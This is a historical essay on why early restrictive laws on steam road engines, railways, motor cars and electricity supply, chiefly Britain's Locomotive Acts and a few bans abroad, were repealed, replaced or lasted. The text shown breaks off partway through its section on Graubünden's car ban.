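# Why early restrictive rules on new technologies were repealed and what lasted

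## Kinds of restrictive rule and the ways they end

From 1840 onwards the British Parliament passed many laws on four new technologies: steam engines on ordinary roads, railways, motor cars and public electricity supply. Many of these laws contained restrictive rules, which are limits on who may use a technology, where, how fast or on what terms. Some of the rules lasted only a few years, Parliament rewrote others several times, and rules derived from a few are still in force. The most famous, from 1865, required someone with a red flag to walk ahead of every self-propelled vehicle on the road. Legislators have faced similar choices about artificial intelligence since 2023, and enough time has passed to know what became of the older laws.

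### Four technologies and what people feared from them

The road locomotive was a self-propelled engine for ordinary roads, typically a heavy steam traction engine that hauled waggons or travelled between farms to thresh and plough. Lighter steam carriages came earlier. John Agnew, who has written on the history of traction engines, cites a report that one made 158 passenger trips in London in about a month of 1836. Parliament passed its first general law on road locomotives in 1861, after several years of trials with heavy engines. People feared that the engines would frighten horses, block lanes, wear out roads and break bridges. In a Commons debate of 1865, the Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, called them "formidable affairs in narrow lanes" and spoke of fatal accidents, according to Hansard, the parliamentary record.

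Railway locomotives ran on their own track, so the main danger was to the people on board, many of whom could die in a single collision or derailment. Parliament began general supervision of railways with the *Railway Regulation Act 1840* (vLex), giving "the Safety of the public" as its reason in the preamble. The Act required companies to give the Board of Trade, the government department for commerce, a month's notice before opening a line.

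Motor cars came under an 1865 law that Parliament had written with steam engines in mind, because it covered any locomotive "propelled by Steam or any other than Animal Power" (quoted in Mental Floss' *Ridiculous U.K. Traffic Laws of Yore*). In 1896 Parliament created a separate class, the light locomotive, for vehicles that weighed under three tons unladen and gave off no visible smoke or vapour in normal running. The conditions in vLex's *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* give a fair idea of the worries of the time. They included a speed limit of 14 miles an hour, a bell, a lamp at night and regulations on keeping petroleum.

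Public electricity supply means generating current centrally and selling it to many customers through shared cables. Around 1879 Parliament began to allow local trials through private Acts, which are laws for a single named body. According to Econlib's *A Plea for Liberty*, a book arguing against socialist legislation, there were seven of these, most of them for five years. A general law, the Electric Lighting Act, followed in 1882. Part of the argument that year was about money and power, not the risk of electrocution or fire. Hansard for July 1882 records the objection that a government department would usurp Parliament's right to grant charters, and that towns would raise local taxes for private purposes.

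### When a restriction is a precaution

A precautionary rule is a restrictive rule that legislators adopt before anyone has measured the harm well. The distinction between precautionary and other restrictive rules matters for road engines, for example, because Parliament knew much more about some of their harms than about others.

Members of both Houses relied on anecdotes about whether engines frightened horses. Wykeham Martin told the Commons in 1865 that engines had used the narrow streets of Rochester and Chatham for seven years without an accident. Hansard records that the Earl of Caithness told the Lords he had driven an engine 160 miles from Inverness to John o'Groat's without frightening a horse. The two men disagreed about trains. Caithness had never known a horse to take fright at a railway engine running beside a road, while Martin thought a train crossing overhead alarmed horses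 more than an engine in the street did. Such anecdotes cannot establish how often engines caused accidents, and the 1865 rules on warning and escort were wholly precautionary.

In 1878 an MP named Severne gave the Commons figures on road damage. He said that yearly upkeep of roads used by engines had risen from £15 to £60 a mile on one road, and from £26 to £500 in the Oswestry district. The figures deserve some suspicion, because he was arguing for a higher licence fee of £20 and did not separate the engines from other causes of the increase. But they were measurements, so the fee of up to £10 that Parliament allowed counties to charge rested on better evidence than the red flag ever had.

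A precautionary rule can be good or bad. Agnew asks whether the 1865 Act was "a sensible precautionary measure or an obstacle to technological progress", and a rule can start out sensible and become an obstacle as horses, drivers and engines change.

### Six kinds of rule

The bluntest kind of rule bans a technology in a particular place. Under section 5 of the *Locomotive Act 1861*, a Secretary of State could prohibit locomotives throughout a district, or a particular type on every highway in the country. The resulting orders, which historians call banning orders, kept engines off a district's roads for stated hours, usually the whole daytime, but allowed them at night.

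Some rules allow a vehicle on the road but limit its speed and require a minimum crew. In 1865 Parliament limited road locomotives to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required a crew of at least three.

Terms of ownership restrict the business without regulating the machine itself. The main example is compulsory purchase, a public body's right to buy a private undertaking on terms set by law. Hansard records that the electricity bill of 1882 gave local authorities this right after 15 years, at the value of the plant and with nothing for goodwill. The Lords extended the term to 21 years, and an Act of 1888 extended it to 42. An investor might care far more about the length of this term than about any safety rule.

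Technical limits restrict the design of the machine itself. The *Highways and Locomotives (Amendment) Act 1878* limited locomotives to nine feet in width and 14 tons in weight unless a local authority gave special permission. An engine pulling a load also needed driving-wheel tyres two inches wide for every ton it weighed. A ten-ton engine with wheels five feet or less in diameter therefore needed tyres 20 inches wide, which spread its weight and protected the road surface.

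Duties on operators include registration, licensing, inspection and fitting equipment such as lamps. These rules allow a machine to run provided that the operator meets a condition, such as giving notice before opening a railway, taking out a county licence, or painting the owner's name on the engine.

Liability rules make the owner pay after damage is done. Section 124 of the *Railways Clauses Consolidation Act, 1845* made the owners of engines and carriages liable for harm done on the railway by their vehicles or staff. Some members of Parliament preferred this approach for roads too. In the 1865 debate, a Mr Warner said the public's real security was the owners' liability, and Grey had words added to the bill so that injured people could still sue even if the owner had obeyed the other rules.

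The kinds overlap. A rule about smoke is a technical limit if it describes how the maker must build the engine, and a duty if it describes how the driver must run it. Members of Parliament argued over this distinction in 1878, and Parliament ended up imposing both kinds of rule.

### How a rule ends

A rule is repealed when a later law removes it, and replaced when the later law also sets a new rule on the same matter. Readers who look only at the older Act can easily mistake replacement for simple repeal. Four consecutive sections of the 1878 Act, on weight, escort, smoke and hours of travel, each replace an earlier English rule.

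A carve-out keeps the old rule but exempts a class of users or machines from it. In 1896, for example, Parliament exempted light locomotives from the older restrictions. This had the same effect as repeal for motorists, but the restrictions still applied to heavy locomotives such as traction engines.

An expiry clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. The 1865 Act was due to expire on 1 September 1867, according to the reference article *Locomotive Acts*, but Parliament kept renewing it, and its formal repeal took effect only in 1931. As late as 1916, Commercial Motor's *The Law of Locomotives* quoted the Act's rule on lights as current law. One law's expiry can also be tied to another's. The part of the 1878 Act that dealt with locomotives was to last only as long as the 1865 Act did.

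Under non-enforcement, a rule remains law but officials stop applying it, or never start. In the 1878 debate, recorded in Hansard, Clare Read said that no locomotive yet invented could consume all its own smoke. He believed that railway engines were under the same legal duty, and he was not aware that they complied. Owners of road engines, however, were prosecuted. George Sclater-Booth, the minister in charge of the bill, said that the smoke rule had led to hardship and unjust prosecutions. A rule that nobody can meet may go unenforced for years and still be used against an individual owner whose neighbours complain.

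Preemption occurs when a higher level of government overrides state or local rules. Sclater-Booth gave the usual argument for it in the same debate, saying it would be "intolerable" if an engine could not pass from one county to the next without meeting different rules and penalties. He did not apply the principle fully, since counties could still close their roads to engines for up to eight consecutive hours in every 24. The 1896 carve-out went further by freeing light locomotives from restrictions in local Acts as well as national ones.

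### Why "repealed" is too coarse a verdict

Most Acts contain many rules, which can end at different times and in different ways. The *Locomotive Act 1861*, for example, has no single meaningful repeal date, as its amendment notes show unusually clearly. Parliament removed four of its 15 sections in 1865, including the power to issue banning orders and the original speed limits. It removed two more in 1878, three in 1930 and one in 1980. In 1993 it repealed another two and most of the scale of tolls, but kept the scale for two named bridges. The section on damage to bridges lasted until 2004.

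People who had to work with these laws complained that Parliament amended them piecemeal. In 1865 the Earl of Longford asked the Lords why Parliament could not repeal the old Act outright and write a complete new one. Half a century later, a barrister writing in Commercial Motor warned readers that each Act had changed parts of earlier ones, so they had to keep checking whether a given section was still in force.

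Formal dates can also make a rule seem to have lasted longer than it did in practice. The Acts of 1878 and 1898 stayed on the statute book until 1993, when Parliament removed them in a general clearance of old laws, but this does not show that anyone was still applying their rules on steam engines in 1992. A rule should therefore count as durable only if it, or a recognisable successor, is still in force and applied decades later. Deciding what is "recognisable" calls for judgement, but a reasonable reading is that the later rule puts much the same duty on much the same people, against the same danger.

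The 1865 red flag rule combined several duties. One member of the crew had to walk at least 60 yards ahead of the engine, display a red flag, warn riders, signal to the driver to stop, and help horses past. By 1877, critics recorded in Hansard were calling the flag useless and citing evidence given to a parliamentary committee that it frightened horses. A year later, Sclater-Booth said everyone agreed on getting rid of the flag.

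Members disagreed about the attendant who carried the flag. They understood the bill of July 1878 to mean that the attendant would now walk beside the engine. Beresford Hope objected that the colour of the "red rag" did not matter, but that an attendant at the side would be too late to help a carriage coming round a bend in a narrow lane. The Commons passed the clause anyway, by 185 votes to 76. But the Act that became law in August dropped the flag and required the attendant to walk at least 20 yards ahead, which gave the objectors much of what they wanted.

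The flag lasted 13 years as a national rule in England. It may have lasted longer in some places, since Worcester People and Places' *Early Restrictions on Mechanical Vehicles* (2023) says local authorities could still insist on one after 1878. The 1878 Act's section on escorts contains no such power, though a county might have found one in its general authority to regulate engines by byelaw. For heavy engines in England and Wales, the attendant had to walk until an Act of 1898 let him ride, provided that he could still help people with horses. In Scotland the duty to walk was still in force in 1906, when a member of Parliament blamed it for the deaths of men who grew tired of walking and rode on the engine's draw bar (Hansard, 1906). Popular accounts usually misdate the end of the red flag to 1896. Motor Sport's *Red Flag* traces that mistake to the motorists' run from London to Brighton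 that November, which marked the start of the new Act for light vehicles.

The main British laws on the four technologies, in order of date, are these:

| Year | Law | Technology | Main restrictive rules or changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1840 | Railway Regulation Act | Railways | Notice before opening a line |
| 1845 | Railways Clauses Consolidation Act | Railways | Approval of engines; owners' liability |
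| 1861 | Locomotive Act | Road locomotives | Tolls, weight, speed, power to ban |
| 1865 | Locomotives Act | Road locomotives | Lower speeds, crew of three, red flag |
| 1871 | Regulation of Railways Act | Railways | Accident inquiries with public reports |
| 1878 | Highways and Locomotives (Amendment) Act | Road locomotives | New escort rule, tyre widths, county licences |
| 1882 | Electric Lighting Act | Electricity supply | Licences; compulsory purchase after 21 years |
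| 1888 | Electric Lighting Act | Electricity supply | Purchase term of 42 years |
| 1896 | Locomotives on Highways Act | Motor cars | Carve-out for light locomotives; 14 mph ceiling |
| 1898 | Locomotives Act | Road locomotives | County licences and plates; local road closures |
| 1903 | Motor Car Act | Motor cars | Higher speed limit; registration |
| 1930 | Road Traffic Act | Road vehicles | Repeal of the 1865 Act; compulsory insurance |
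| 1934 | Road Traffic Act | Road vehicles | 30 mph limit in built-up areas |

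## Limits on speed and crew: Britain's Locomotive Acts, 1861 to 1896

Parliament tightened some of Britain's limits on the speed and crew of road locomotives before easing them. The 1861 limits were fairly generous, but a minister had the power to keep engines off the roads by day. In 1865 Parliament removed that power and, in exchange, imposed much lower speed limits. It changed the escort rule in 1878, and in 1896 it exempted motor cars from nearly all of these rules but left traction engines under the old law.

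### Banning orders and the steam plough

When the Commons debated an early version of the first Act in June 1860, nobody knew what heavy engines would do to the roads, and the bill's supporters called it "a tentative measure". According to Hansard, one speaker, evidently the minister concerned, had at first thought that an engine pulling a train of waggons could never be allowed on a public highway, but then found that such engines were already at work in many parts of the country. He agreed to legalise them, provided that the government could act quickly against a dangerous one, since a prosecution for nuisance would take too long. Another member wanted the bill simply to punish people who used dangerous engines, as the law punished larceny, rather than let a minister prohibit them. The Commons kept the minister's power, which became the power to ban engines by order.

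The other limits were loose by later standards. The *Locomotive Act 1861* allowed 10 miles an hour on open roads and 5 in towns and villages, and required a crew of only two. It also brought tolls on steam engines into line with those on horse-drawn traffic. Nicholson (1982) writes in *The Losing Battle, 1861–81*, a chapter of a history of the British motor car, that the number of steam vehicles on the roads grew faster as a result. In the month the Act passed, a new traction engine company offered the public £30,000 worth of shares and emphasized the equal tolls in its prospectus.

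The banning orders then affected a group Parliament had not considered, the owners of steam ploughing engines. A ploughing engine stood at the edge of a field and hauled a plough across it on a steel rope. Contractors owned many of these engines and took them from farm to farm by road. Agnew describes how the orders hampered this work more and more from 1862, because an engine could not travel by day even from one field to the next. Lord Kinnaird, who owned two engines and had farms five miles apart, told the Lords in 1865 that it was very hard to get an engine into a field in the dark, and that he would have to give his engines up if the night-only rule applied to him. Agnew notes that ministers never issued an order in Scotland, where Kinnaird farmed, so the rule had not been applied to him.

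Sir George Grey, the Home Secretary, defended the orders in the Commons. According to Hansard, he said that he had never banned engines outright anywhere. He said he had only limited their hours, generally to between ten or eleven at night and six or seven in the morning, and only when local authorities, magistrates and the chief constable supported the request. But according to Agnew's notes, a minority of local people obtained two of the orders, one of them at Eastry in Kent. In the other case, a newspaper doubted whether the chief constable, who objected strongly to steam engines, had ever seen one.

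It is hard to say how much work the orders stopped. The Earl of Hardwicke, who was steering the 1865 bill through the Lords, said they had almost entirely stopped a valuable form of traction (Hansard). He was probably exaggerating, given the growth Nicholson describes and the engines one MP met daily in the streets of Rochester. Grey himself accepted that farmers and engine owners had a reasonable complaint.

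### The bargain of 1865

The engine maker Thomas Aveling and others campaigned against the orders in the winter of 1864–65 and sent a delegation to Grey. In March 1865 three MPs, Holland, Sir Edward Dering and Sir John Hay, brought in a bill to regulate locomotives "for agricultural and other purposes" (Hansard's title). It would mainly repeal the power to issue banning orders. Grey said he was not anxious to keep the power, but he wanted another form of control in its place.

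The bill's promoters offered speed limits of 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns, along with a third crew member who would walk ahead to warn people with horses. The crew member needed the low speed limits, because nobody on foot could stay ahead of an engine doing 10 miles an hour. The driver also had to stop when anyone with a horse signalled, and could not sound the whistle.

In return, the bill let engine owners travel in daylight and raised the maximum width from seven feet to nine and the maximum weight from 12 tons to 14. It also relaxed a rule that had kept working steam engines at least 25 yards from a road. One MP explained that under the old rule, farmers using a pair of ploughing engines would have to leave a strip unploughed along every roadside field. The Commons agreed to let them plough it if someone stood in the road to help horses past.

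MPs argued over how far ahead the third man should walk. Fellowes wanted 100 yards. Sir William Miles replied that the driver would often lose sight of a man at that distance, especially near towns, and Bentinck preferred him directly in front of the engine. Sir Baldwin Leighton suspected that the third man would spend the journey chatting to the man on the engine unless the law made him walk ahead.

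At this stage the bill required a distance of "not less than sixty yards". The Commons voted by 90 to 32 to change "less" to "more", which turned the minimum into a maximum, and then by 73 to 35 to keep the figure of sixty instead of a hundred. One MP joked that the men would need a string round their wrists to stay within that distance. In the Lords, the Earl of Carnarvon pointed out that a man could now obey the law by walking five or ten yards ahead, where he would be no use as a warning.

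The Lords sent the bill to a select committee. Kinnaird complained that the choice of members looked like an attempt to defeat the bill "by a side-wind" (Hansard). The bill survived, but the Act of 5 July 1865 differed from the version the Commons had passed. It again set the distance at "not less than" sixty yards, and it now required the man to carry a red flag. Nobody had mentioned a flag in the Commons committee or in the Lords' main debate, where Carnarvon spoke of a man signalling with his hand. The flag requirement, the Act's most famous rule, therefore probably came from the Lords committee in the last weeks before the bill became law.

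Farmers had won the right to use country roads by day, but a town on the route could still hold up their engines until nightfall. Ayrton, a London MP, had insisted on some local control over engines in the capital, and Grey suggested giving the same power to every city and borough. Holland, who was in charge of the bill, warned that farm engines might have to make long detours round county towns. The Act nevertheless let town authorities restrict hours, and they soon did. Agnew lists new orders in Bury St Edmunds, Cambridge, Dover, London and Stoke-upon-Trent between September and November 1865. One allowed engines to move only between three and eight in the morning, and the others only at night and until six, seven or nine in the morning.

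### Did railway and horse interests produce the Act?

A common explanation for the 1865 Act is that competitors lobbied for it. On the Act's 150th anniversary, The Independent (2015) said it followed "intense lobbying from horse-drawn carriage operators and the public railway industry". Reference works often cite A. J. Smith's *Privatized Infrastructure* (1999) for the same claim.

Supporters of steam farming introduced the bill and people who disliked engines tried to stop it, so the parliamentary record is mostly evidence against the idea that railway companies or coach owners were behind it. Greenwood, who had seen an engine at work near his home, moved to reject the bill at its last stage in the Commons because he thought engines would ruin narrow roads (Hansard). In the Lords, Viscount Melville at first considered doing the same, because the bill took away the Home Secretary's power.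 A railway company or coach owner who wanted engines off the road would have done better to keep the 1861 Act, under which a minister could confine them to the hours of darkness.

Railways also had less reason to fear these engines than the story implies, because some of them brought the railways business. In the 1860 debate, a speaker described engines in the north of England that carried coal from railway stations into towns.

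The story fits the steam carriages of the 1830s much better. John Henry Knight, an early motorist, wrote in 1906 that turnpike trustees, coach proprietors and railway companies had killed off steam coaches about seventy years earlier with excessive tolls and hostile Acts. Agnew cites an 1833 newspaper report that a court found a London omnibus driver guilty of deliberately damaging a steam carriage. In 1877 an MP recalled that road trustees opposed to a passenger service near Glasgow had raised the tolls and then covered the road with broken stone. He said the strain eventually burst a boiler and killed the passengers (Hansard). Later writers may have associated the rivalry of the 1830s with the better-known Act of 1865.

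A hostile peer could have influenced the text when the flag requirement was added, and Hansard does not record private conversations. The papers of a railway company or a coach owners' association might still show that somebody lobbied for it. Without such evidence, there is a strong case that farmers and engine makers asked for most of the Act and only a weak one that competitors produced it.

### From the committee of 1873 to the Act of 1878

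Parliament had meant the 1865 Act to be temporary, so it had to revisit it regularly. In 1871 the Earl of Dunmore proposed a bill in the Lords to allow higher speeds. The Earl of Morley was cautious about the bill, but he agreed that the man with the flag was more likely to frighten horses than to protect anyone. Captain Tyler of the Board of Trade had reported in favour of the bill, with some safeguards (Hansard).

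A Commons select committee that took evidence in 1873 found that even witnesses who opposed the engines admitted that horses soon got used to them. It recommended putting the law into one permanent Act. An MP said four years later that 12 of the committee's 15 witnesses had an interest in making or promoting engines, which weakens its evidence. Several of the MPs who wanted restrictions had seen engines damage roads in their own districts, so Elton Engineering Books' *Locomotives on Roads*, a bookseller's description of the committee's report, oversimplifies when it attributes the restrictions to "public prejudice against steam power on roads".

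By 1877 engines were common enough that few MPs proposed to ban them. One MP said they were nearly as common in Kent as carriers' carts, and manufacturers reported that their use had grown faster in the previous five years than ever before. Colonel Chaplin introduced a bill that year to consolidate the law. The man in front would wear a red hatband marked "Locomotive" in white letters instead of carrying a flag. Another member dismissed this idea as mere playing.

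The main objection to Chaplin's bill was that turnpike tolls were disappearing, so ratepayers would have to repair the roads that engines broke up. One member said the yearly cost of a road he knew had risen from £23 to £119 a mile after an engine began using it. Sclater-Booth, the minister responsible, did not want to restrict engines needlessly, but thought owners should accept new rules in return for any concessions. Chaplin withdrew the bill.

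Sclater-Booth's own bill, which became the 1878 Act, was another exchange. Owners no longer had to have a flag carried or consume all their smoke, but in return they faced county licence fees and detailed rules on wheels. Colonel Beaumont tried to cut the crew to two, telling the Commons that the third man's job seemed to be "to frighten the horses first and render assistance afterwards" (Hansard). Sclater-Booth refused because he thought it almost impossible to specify in advance when a third person would be necessary.

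In England the third man still had to walk ahead, but the wording that the UK Parliament finally adopted required him only to help horses past "in case of need". He no longer had to warn riders or signal the driver to stop. The low speed limits did not change.

Farmers also lost part of what they had won in 1865. Parliament now let counties as well as towns close their roads to locomotives for part of the day. These closures were shorter than the old banning orders, but they could again cover country roads.

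### Motor cars and the carve-out of 1896

Parliament did not have motor cars in mind when it passed these Acts, but all of them applied to cars. Lord Harris, who introduced the government's bill in the Lords in April 1896, blamed the legal definition of a locomotive, which the courts had applied to any vehicle not propelled by a horse or the rider's own legs. They had held that a motor tricycle needed three attendants, one of them walking ahead with a flag (Hansard). In 1895 magistrates in Farnham fined Knight and his driver over a small petrol car weighing about a quarter of a ton.

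Henry Chaplin, the minister responsible as President of the Local Government Board, argued for change in the Commons in June 1896 on the grounds that Britain was missing something other countries had. He said that cars would provide cheap and convenient transport, that France and America already used them widely, and that foreigners held the chief patents. If the bill passed, he expected a large new trade like the one in bicycles, more employment, and lower costs for farmers taking produce to market (Hansard). He did not claim that the old rules had failed to protect anyone.

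Both ministers described the flag as if it were still compulsory, although Parliament had dropped it for England 18 years earlier. They may have been describing local practice, because some councils still demanded a flag, and West Sussex wanted a second one behind the vehicle.

Britain had very few cars at the time. No official count exists, because registration began only under the Motor Car Act of 1903. But Harris told the Lords that his department had "no experience of these light locomotives in this country" and had drafted the bill without it. About thirty vehicles took part when motorists celebrated the new law by driving from London to Brighton that November. The pressure for the exemption came from people who hoped to make, sell or own cars, and hardly anyone yet depended on one.

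Opposition in the Commons was mild. Dr Tanner defended cab drivers and "genuine sport", and said the machines cost £250 and would break down within a fortnight. J. Daly feared for Irish horse breeding. Several county members worried more about the roads, because the weight limit had risen from two tons to four since the government first introduced the bill. Henry Hobhouse wanted to return to two tons and let people experiment on a small scale first, but the final limit was three tons.

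MPs barely knew the car when they debated how to limit its speed. Chaplin wanted to leave speed to regulations. Luttrell moved to set a maximum of 14 miles an hour in the Act itself, because he doubted that the existing law against furious driving would work for cars. He said police judged furious driving partly by how hard the horse was working, whereas a car would run as smoothly at one speed as at another. Several members, one of them citing the Central Chamber of Agriculture, preferred 10 miles an hour, and an Irish member suggested a limit halfway between the two (Hansard).

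The Solicitor General found a compromise in which Parliament would set a ceiling of 14 miles an hour and the Local Government Board could prescribe "any less speed". The Board soon used this power to lower the limit to 12. In June, A. J. Mundella had urged MPs to keep speeds and wheel widths out of the Act so that regulators could adapt the rules as the invention developed.

Heavy engines gained nothing from the 1896 Act. In March 1903 a War Department driver appeared before magistrates for driving at more than 3 miles an hour at Aldershot, where the limit was still 2. In *Cooper v Hawkins*, the court held that the 1865 speed limit did not bind the Crown, a defence that a private owner would not have had. A later order on heavy motor cars raised the exemption's weight limit from three tons to five. Commercial Motor's *The Law of Heavy Motorcars* complained that police often wrongly summoned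 drivers of heavy motor cars under the rules for locomotives.

### What fell and what stayed

The table sets out the main provisions for England. The last column covers only light locomotives, since heavier engines stayed under the older rules.

| Provision | 1861 | 1865 | 1878 | Light locomotives, 1896 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed in country / town | 10 / 5 mph | 4 / 2 mph | 4 / 2 mph | 14 mph, or less by regulation |
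| Minimum crew | 2 | 3 | 3 | No special rule |
| Person walking ahead | None | 60 yards, with red flag | 20 yards, no flag | None |
| Lights at night | Two in front | Two in front | Two in front | One lamp |
| Maximum weight | 12 tons | 14 tons | 14 tons | Under 3 tons |
| Smoke | Engine must consume it | Engine must consume it | Engine built to consume it | None visible in normal running |
| Who could restrict hours or places | Home Secretary | Town authorities | Counties and larger towns | Local Government Board |
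| Licence fee | None | None | Up to £10 a year | None under this Act |

The walking attendant, the crew of three and the walking-pace speed limits disappeared for cars, but cars still had to carry lights and obey a speed limit. The weight limit, which for traction engines was the most an owner could put on the road without special permission, determined which vehicles were light enough for the exemption given to cars. Councils could still ban light locomotives from weak bridges.

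The right to sue for damage also lasted, but for a different reason. It existed under the ordinary law and Grey's amendment of 1865 only preserved it, so it did not depend on the Act remaining in force.

To see what the rules meant in practice, suppose that four of Kinnaird's five miles between farms are open road, the other runs through a village, and the engine can reach whatever speed the law allows.

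Under the 1861 Act, two people could make the journey in 36 minutes at any hour. If a banning order applied, they could not start until ten at night, so an engine that finished a field at noon stood idle for ten hours. Under the 1865 Act, the same journey took at least 90 minutes and three people, one of whom walked the whole way with a flag. The labour rose from 1.2 working hours to 4.5, but the engine could leave at noon and start on the next field by half past one. Farmers in districts with a banning order therefore gained from the change, while those elsewhere paid more for a slower journey.

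The 1878 Act did not change the journey time or the size of the crew. The person walking ahead no longer had to carry a flag and could walk forty yards closer to the engine, but the county could now charge for a licence or close the road for up to eight hours. Nothing changed for the ploughing engine in 1896, because it was far too heavy for the new exemption. A farmer with a light motor van could now travel five miles alone in about 21 minutes at the statutory speed limit, or 25 minutes at the 12 miles an hour that the Board allowed.

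### Did the Acts cost Britain a motor industry?

The Independent quotes a writer who said the 1865 Act effectively halted British innovation in powered road vehicles for more than 25 years. Some people made similar claims at the time, including Mundella, who told the Commons in 1896 that Britain had "handicapped" itself "by legislation too much already". He also blamed legislation for the country's slow progress in electricity and telephones.

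The case that the Acts did serious harm is strongest for light passenger vehicles. A steam carriage limited to 4 miles an hour and required to have three attendants offered little advantage over walking. In 1877 an MP hoped that light passenger engines would soon run on the roads at nine or ten miles an hour, but the law made it pointless to build them for use in Britain. Harris thought it "obviously impossible" to manufacture and use light locomotives under the existing rules.

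However, some kinds of powered road vehicle continued to develop under the Act. Makers of traction engines improved the wheels and other parts while it was in force, and they sold more engines in the 1870s than before. Nicholson writes that the 1861 Act encouraged steam-powered road transport in general, but that the promoters who had done most to get it passed gained least from it.

Timing also limits how much the Acts could have held back the British motor industry. Steam carriages had largely vanished from British roads before Parliament passed the first of the Acts, so the Acts did not cause their decline. Agnew's sources for the 1830s describe boiler accidents and frequent stops for water as well as hostile road trustees. No country had a car industry in the 1870s. Light motor vehicles developed in France and Germany in the 1880s and early 1890s, so British law could have held back a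 car industry for only about a decade. Enforcement was patchy even then. In July 1895, Evelyn Ellis drove an imported car from Southampton to Datchet and on to Malvern, and the authorities declined to prosecute him although he tried to provoke them.

On this evidence, the Acts seem to have delayed cars by several years and light steam vehicles by longer. The harm came mainly from the broad definition of a locomotive. Rules that were tolerable for a ten-ton ploughing engine also covered petrol cars and motor tricycles, and Parliament did not separate them until 1896.

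## Outright bans on a machine in a place

Some legislators outside Britain banned a machine from a place at all hours, whereas Britain's banning orders of the 1860s usually kept steam engines off the roads only by day. Prince Edward Island in Canada and the Swiss canton of Graubünden, for example, banned cars but later allowed them. Mackinac Island in Michigan has banned cars since 1898.

Some bans deprive people of a service, such as a fast journey to a doctor, while others leave them another way to get it. New York forced steam locomotives off Park Avenue, but trains kept running there on electric power. The difference is one of degree, because the substitute may be slower or more expensive than the banned machine and can fall further behind as the machine improves.

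### Steam locomotives on two railways

In 1829 the company planning a railway from Newcastle to Carlisle promised landowners along the route that it would not use locomotives, and Parliament wrote the promise into the company's Act. Horses could still pull the trains. The ban had little effect at first because the company had no line to run trains on. When it opened the railway in March 1835, it began using locomotives immediately. A landowner named Grey won an injunction from the Court of Chancery ordering the company to stop.

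According to Hansard's record of a Lords debate in June 1835, better engines and fuel had reduced the nuisance, and the owners of 59 of the line's 60 miles had agreed to let locomotives run. Grey and a Mr Graham, who held shares in the company, owned the other mile. The company had paid Grey £3,000 when he withdrew his opposition to the original bill. In May 1835 he also agreed to stop opposing the new bill, which lifted the statutory ban on locomotives, in return for the company's private promise never to ask Parliament for permission to burn raw coal or any equally offensive fuel.

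The Bishop of Hereford still wanted to keep locomotives off the line on Sundays, and argued that Parliament had given the landowners its word. The Duke of Richmond replied that a ban would not prevent Sunday travel, because the company would use horses that day. The Lords rejected the Sunday clause by 40 votes to 19 and passed the bill.

New York's ban followed a 1902 collision in the Park Avenue Tunnel. Smoke blinded an engine driver, who ran his train into another and killed 15 people, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Remembering When Grand Central Station’s Trains Went Electric*. Smithsonian Magazine describes a half-hearted attempt to deal with complaints about the tunnel's smoke as early as the 1870s.

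Brennan (2001), in *Steam Railroad Laws in New York City*, found from the statute of 7 May 1903 that the resulting ban on steam locomotives covered only Park Avenue south of the Harlem River, the approach to Grand Central, although many accounts describe it as applying throughout the city or in all of Manhattan. The legislature gave the railways about five years to comply. It allowed them to use electricity, compressed air or any other power that did not involve combustion in the motor, and the mayor could permit steam if the new system temporarily failed. The same Act provided the powers to close streets and take property for a new terminal.

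This law deserves only part of the credit for electrification. According to the railway blog Hicks Car Works (2025), New York Central president William Newman announced the change within a week of the crash, over a year before the Act. The company had already been considering electric trains because about 700 trains a day used Grand Central. With that much traffic, the Act's penalty of $500 a day came to roughly 70 cents a train.

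The deadline probably mattered more than the fine. According to Seton Hall University's *Park Avenue Rail Tunnel*, the New York Central had until 1 July 1908 to solve the terminal's problems or lose its access to midtown Manhattan. The law also affected the New Haven railway, which ran commuter trains into the city. Its managers expected changing locomotives at the city limits to cause serious delays, so they chose to run entirely on electric power, as ETHW's *AC Electrification of the New York, New Haven, & Hartford Railroad* explains. The railways paid for the work, partly by selling the right to build above the buried tracks.

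In 1923 the state passed a much broader law requiring every railway in New York City, including freight lines, to use electricity from 1926. Brennan notes that the legislature soon let regulators postpone the deadline by up to five years, that the regulators accepted diesel-electric engines as good enough, and that the legislature repealed the law in 1930. One plausible reason the outcomes differed is that electrification paid for itself on a crowded passenger line but not on a dockside railway with a few freight trains.

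Brennan found no repeal of the 1903 ban, which would also prohibit diesel engines on Park Avenue if it is still law. He concluded that people forgot about the ban once the terminal was complete. It no longer needed enforcing because the railways had no reason to go back to steam.

### Cars on Prince Edward Island

The legislature of Prince Edward Island banned motor vehicles from every public road in 1908, when the province had seven cars. It exempted steam road rollers and vehicles on rails, according to a local history digitised by Island Archives (2023). Drivers risked a $500 fine or six months in jail. The legislature was trying to satisfy rural horse owners, who thought cars would scare their animals and cause accidents (Island Archives, *Second Automobile on P.E.I*, 2023).

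The few owners lobbied against the ban, at first without success. In January 1911 a New Zealand newspaper, the Lake Wakatip Mail (1911), cited an American consulate report that the legislature had unanimously refused to repeal the ban. Two years later legislators allowed cars on the roads on Mondays, Wednesdays and Thursdays. After an outcry, the government asked the public to vote at school district meetings. An estimated nine in ten voters wanted to keep the ban, but the government suppressed the results.

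It then let each school district decide when to open its roads. Kinkora and Middleton opened theirs in 1917, according to another local history in the Island Archives. Until the rest followed, motorists who reached a closed district had to have their cars towed by a horse or put on a train. Each district that opened its roads therefore made the remaining closures more of a nuisance. A further Act opened all roads every day of the week. One of the Island Archives histories dates this to 1918, but other accounts give 1919.

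Stewart (1978), in *The Island Meets the Auto*, asks whether the ban was ludicrous, as some historians had implied, or a logical response to conditions on the island. In 1908 it was fairly logical, because horses did nearly all the work on the roads, hardly anyone owned a car, and no through traffic crossed the island. The province replaced the ban with other rules. Statistics Canada's official yearbook for 1920 lists compulsory registration, an annual tax and a minimum age for drivers. Visitors paid the tax only if they used their cars in the province for more than four weeks a year.

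### Graubünden's repeated votes

Graubünden is a large, thinly populated canton in the Alps, with roads over the passes to Italy. On 17 August 1900 its government, the Small Council, banned cars on all the canton's roads because some cars had endangered mail coaches and other horse-drawn traffic. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court gives this date and reason in *Urteil vom 1. Oktober 1920* (1920), its judgment on a later challenge to the ban. *Graubünden* (Landwehr, 2024) dates the order a week later.

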